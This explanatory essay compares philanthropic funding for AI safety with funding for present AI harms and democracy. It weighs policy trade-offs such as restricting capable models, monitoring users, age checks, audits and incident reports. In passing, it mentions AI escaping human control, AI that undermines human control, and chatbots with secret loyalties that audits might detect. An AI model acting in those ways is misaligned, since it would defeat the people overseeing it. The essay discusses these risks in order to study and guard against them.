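Spending on AI safety has grown fast. The largest funder by far is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. According to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) covers Coefficient and a dozen other funders. Its estimates add up to about $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. These totals count some money twice, where one funder gives through another.

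Nobody seems to keep a similar tally for present harms or democracy. One large commitment came in October 2025, when Humanity AI, a coalition of ten American foundations, pledged $500 million over five years. MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* lists the coalition's priorities as democracy, education, culture, work and security. The pledge averages $100 million a year, about 5% of what the AI safety funders expect to give in 2026. The first grants, announced in May 2026, totaled more than $18 million, according to Granted AI's *Ten Foundations, $500 Million, One Pooled Fund*.

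Philanthropy pays for only part of the work on present harms, so these figures don't show that those harms are neglected. Police forces investigate fraud, regulators pursue discrimination and hospitals test medical software, and none of this appears in a list of AI grants. Few public bodies have the job of watching for losses of human agency, such as a council no longer writing its own laws.

The categories also overlap. Humanity AI's security work covers driverless cars and automated credit decisions, which can cause concrete harm. Its democracy work concerns political power, and its culture work is closer to the concern about meaning. Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Commit $500 Million to Curb AI Developers' Influence* describes the whole coalition as an attempt to take back agency.

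Some AI safety funders also pay for work on human agency. The GTR AI Safety Fund supports research on power concentration and on AI's gradual effects on social behaviour, alongside cybersecurity and weapons. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mostly tries to reduce existential risk from AI, recommended $63.1 million of grants in its main 2026 round. About half was for a track called "Freedom", for which the fund had planned only $2–4 million. The track's name is weak evidence of what its grants will achieve, but counting all of this money as "safety" would probably understate spending on agency.

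So far, funding for one area has grown without a visible fall in another. The Humanity AI pledge came during the boom in AI safety funding. Coefficient Giving increased its total giving by over 50% in 2025, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO*. In July 2026 it announced $1 billion for GiveWell, which mainly supports global health charities (*Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion*). Still, if Coefficient had never worried about an AI catastrophe, it might have given some of its AI money to victims of discrimination, or spent all of it on malaria nets. A new pledge can also include grants that a foundation would have made anyway.

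People may be scarcer than money. Coefficient says staff time is its main limit, and a recruitment post, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, estimates that a new AI grantmaker there would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year. Someone who takes that job can't spend the same year assessing projects on wrongful arrests.

Much more money may be coming. TNW describes a projection that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees could give away about $37 billion a year, a tenth of their combined philanthropic assets. That would make it easier to fund work on every kind of harm. But the sum depends on the value of AI companies, so donors might hesitate to support campaigns that would lower that value, such as efforts to stop those companies from becoming too powerful.

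### When a split budget is best

Even a funder with a fixed budget may not have to address only one kind of harm. In the invented example, $10 million would prevent 300 deaths if spent on programme A, which tackles a present harm, and 200 if spent on B, which tackles an AI-aided attack. Suppose returns diminish, so a second $10 million for A would prevent only 100 deaths. A foundation with $20 million should then fund both programmes, because that would prevent 500 deaths, compared with 400 if it spent everything on A.

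The table adds programme C, which protects political freedom, and assumes that a second $10 million for B or C would achieve half as much as the first. The figures for C depend on how many people would have to lose their freedom for the loss to be as bad as one death.

| Programme | Deaths averted, or equivalent, by the first $10 million | By the second $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| A: present harm | 300 | 100 |
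| B: attack | 200 | 100 |
| C: loss of freedom, at 1 to 100 | 500 | 250 |
| C: loss of freedom, at 1 to 1,000 | 50 | 25 |

The foundation should split $20 million between C and A at 1 to 100, and between A and B at 1 to 1,000. Trustees who disagree about the value of freedom can therefore agree to give A $10 million and argue only about the rest. But a split budget can still leave an option out, as C would get nothing at 1 to 1,000 even if the foundation had $30 million.

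Funders run into diminishing returns. In 2026, GiveWell lowered its standard for grants from eight times its benchmark to six, and Coefficient lowered its standard from 2,000 times a different benchmark to 1,000. Both accepted that their last dollars would do less good than before. Coefficient also reports that AI safety has more promising projects than people to work on them, so returns in that field may be holding up better than the lower standards imply.

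Diminishing returns depend on everyone's spending, not just one donor's. A donor with $100,000 is unlikely to exhaust the best opportunities in any field, so she will usually do the most good by giving it all to one programme. Splitting money can also waste it if a project needs a minimum amount to work. For example, half the cost of a testing laboratory may not pay for any tests.

### Policies that force a choice

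Restricting the most powerful AI to a few trusted organisations makes an attack less likely, but gives those organisations more power. Suppose every organisation with an AI model that can design dangerous viruses has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of letting an attacker use it. If 200 organisations have the model, the chance that at least one lets an attacker in is about 18% a year. If only five have it, the chance is about 0.5%. But those five might have abilities that no court, newspaper or rival could match, and plotters would need to win over very few people to control all five.

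One compromise is to allow 20 organisations under separate control, which would make the yearly chance about 2%. That gives most of the protection and leaves more people able to resist a coup. But the estimate depends on each organisation being equally careful, and 20 competing developers might take more risks than five.

Richards and colleagues see a similar conflict over open models. A ban on releasing them might help prevent an AI from escaping human control, but it could undermine rules meant to make AI transparent or prevent monopolies. For example, outside researchers would find it harder to check a model for bias if they could not get a copy. A government could reduce the conflict by restricting only a model's dangerous abilities and guaranteeing access to independent researchers. But it would still have to decide which researchers to trust, and a government determined to stay in power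 might favor its allies.

Monitoring can save users' lives, but it reduces their privacy. Suppose a companion app has a million users and 500 are in danger of suicide. Its software recognises 90% of them but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else, so it flags 450 people who are in danger and nearly 10,000 who are not. If the app shows them all a helpline number, the mistakes do little harm. If it calls the police, they will visit about 22 people who are not in danger for every one who is, and other users may stop telling the app, or anyone else, about their worst thoughts. How much monitoring harms users' autonomy therefore depends heavily on what the company does with a warning and who else can see it.

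Age checks raise a similar problem. Character.AI no longer offers open-ended chats to under-18s, but a company can't reliably keep children out without checking adults too. If it asks for identity documents, a woman who wants to talk about her husband's violence has to reveal her name first. Her bank could instead confirm that she is over 18 without identifying her to the app, but only if she has a bank account. A government that required proof of age for chatbots might also later require it for news sites. And the checks restrict teenagers who may use a chatbot sensibly in order to protect others from becoming dependent on one.

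### Audits and incident reports

Some measures can reduce both kinds of harm. In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, Brauner and Chan argue that present harms and the risk of extinction have common causes. Developers don't know how to make AI reliably do what they intend, and competition encourages companies to release it without enough safety checks. Brauner and Chan helped draft the *Statement on AI Risk* and collect signatures for it, and they wrote partly to answer the charge that the statement was a distraction.

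One of their examples is a health-care algorithm meant to allocate care by need, but which measured need by past spending. Because the health system had spent less on Black patients, the algorithm discriminated against them. In another, the Dutch tax authority used AI-made risk profiles to accuse families of fraud, and wrongly drove tens of thousands of them into poverty. Brauner and Chan point out that people affected by automated welfare systems have had little say in the automation, so the same decision can leave them with less money and less political agency.

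Brauner and Chan propose more democratic control over computing power and data, independent audits, human oversight of critical decisions, and more public money for research on safety and social effects. Audits are probably the clearest example of a measure that addresses both kinds of harm. Auditors have already found bias in facial recognition, and Brauner and Chan think audits could also detect AI that undermines human control. With enough access, one team could test a chatbot for dangerous medical advice, manipulative replies and the secret loyalties that worry Davidson. Much of the work in an audit is getting that access and understanding the system, so testing for another kind of harm may take little extra work.

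Incident reports could also help with both kinds of harm. If a hospital reports that its software missed a tumour, other hospitals can check theirs before another patient dies. The same report helps voters and journalists hold the supplier to account by giving them information it might prefer to keep secret. Reports could also cover what happened when an AI system stopped working. A hospital that had to cancel every colonoscopy during a one-day failure would have learned that its doctors could no longer manage without the software, even if nobody was hurt.

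Work on one kind of harm doesn't automatically help with the other. Auditors look for what the law or their client tells them to look for, so those checking precautions against biological weapons might never consider emotional dependence. Kingsland would probably have had no incident to report before the council rescinded its data-centre ordinance.

Harms that share causes may also need different solutions. A better measure of medical need would correct the health-care algorithm, but it wouldn't show anyone how to control an AI much more capable than its designers. Swoboda and colleagues give the example of removing bias from training data, which some people who worry about extinction would expect to have no effect on that risk. Brauner and Chan themselves accept that the two kinds of work sometimes differ.

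### Agreement without shared reasons

Huw Price wants a "joined-up approach" to short-term and long-term risks, partly so that researchers don't become too specialised. In *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, Sætra and Danaher (2023) suggest borrowing one from corporate risk management. People would place each risk on a grid by likelihood and impact, then decide whether to tolerate it, reduce it, transfer it to someone else or stop the activity that causes it. The effort should be proportionate to the risk, and the responses should work together. For example, a chemical company can prevent spills this year while preparing for a future in which it has to replace its whole business model.

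Society, however, has no equivalent of the directors who can settle arguments about a chemical company's budget. To use the grid, people must also agree on how likely and how bad each harm is, and much of their disagreement is about exactly that. Sætra and Danaher tentatively rate extinction as low in likelihood and very high in impact, but many people on either side would reject at least one of those judgements. Sætra and Danaher also recognise that some critics see the choice of which risks to assess as political. Emily Bender, for instance, has said that people who emphasise existential risk are "not natural allies" of those working on present harms, so she would probably not want to assess risks jointly with them.

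Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas proposed an approach in 2021 that requires less agreement. They applied to AI policy the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people support the same measure for different reasons. Sætra and Danaher mention audits of algorithms and bans on military uses of AI as possible subjects for such agreements. Richards and colleagues, who reject treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority, still expect everyone to agree that autonomous AI should have no place in the chain of command for nuclear weapons. Someone who fears a software error and someone who fears a superintelligence could both vote for a law that keeps it out.

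Such an agreement works best for a simple measure, such as a ban on AI in nuclear command. Audits require many later decisions, such as which systems to inspect and what to test for. If there is time for only 20 tests, people who worry about biological weapons and people who worry about emotional dependence will have to decide how to divide them, and their different reasons for supporting audits will matter again.
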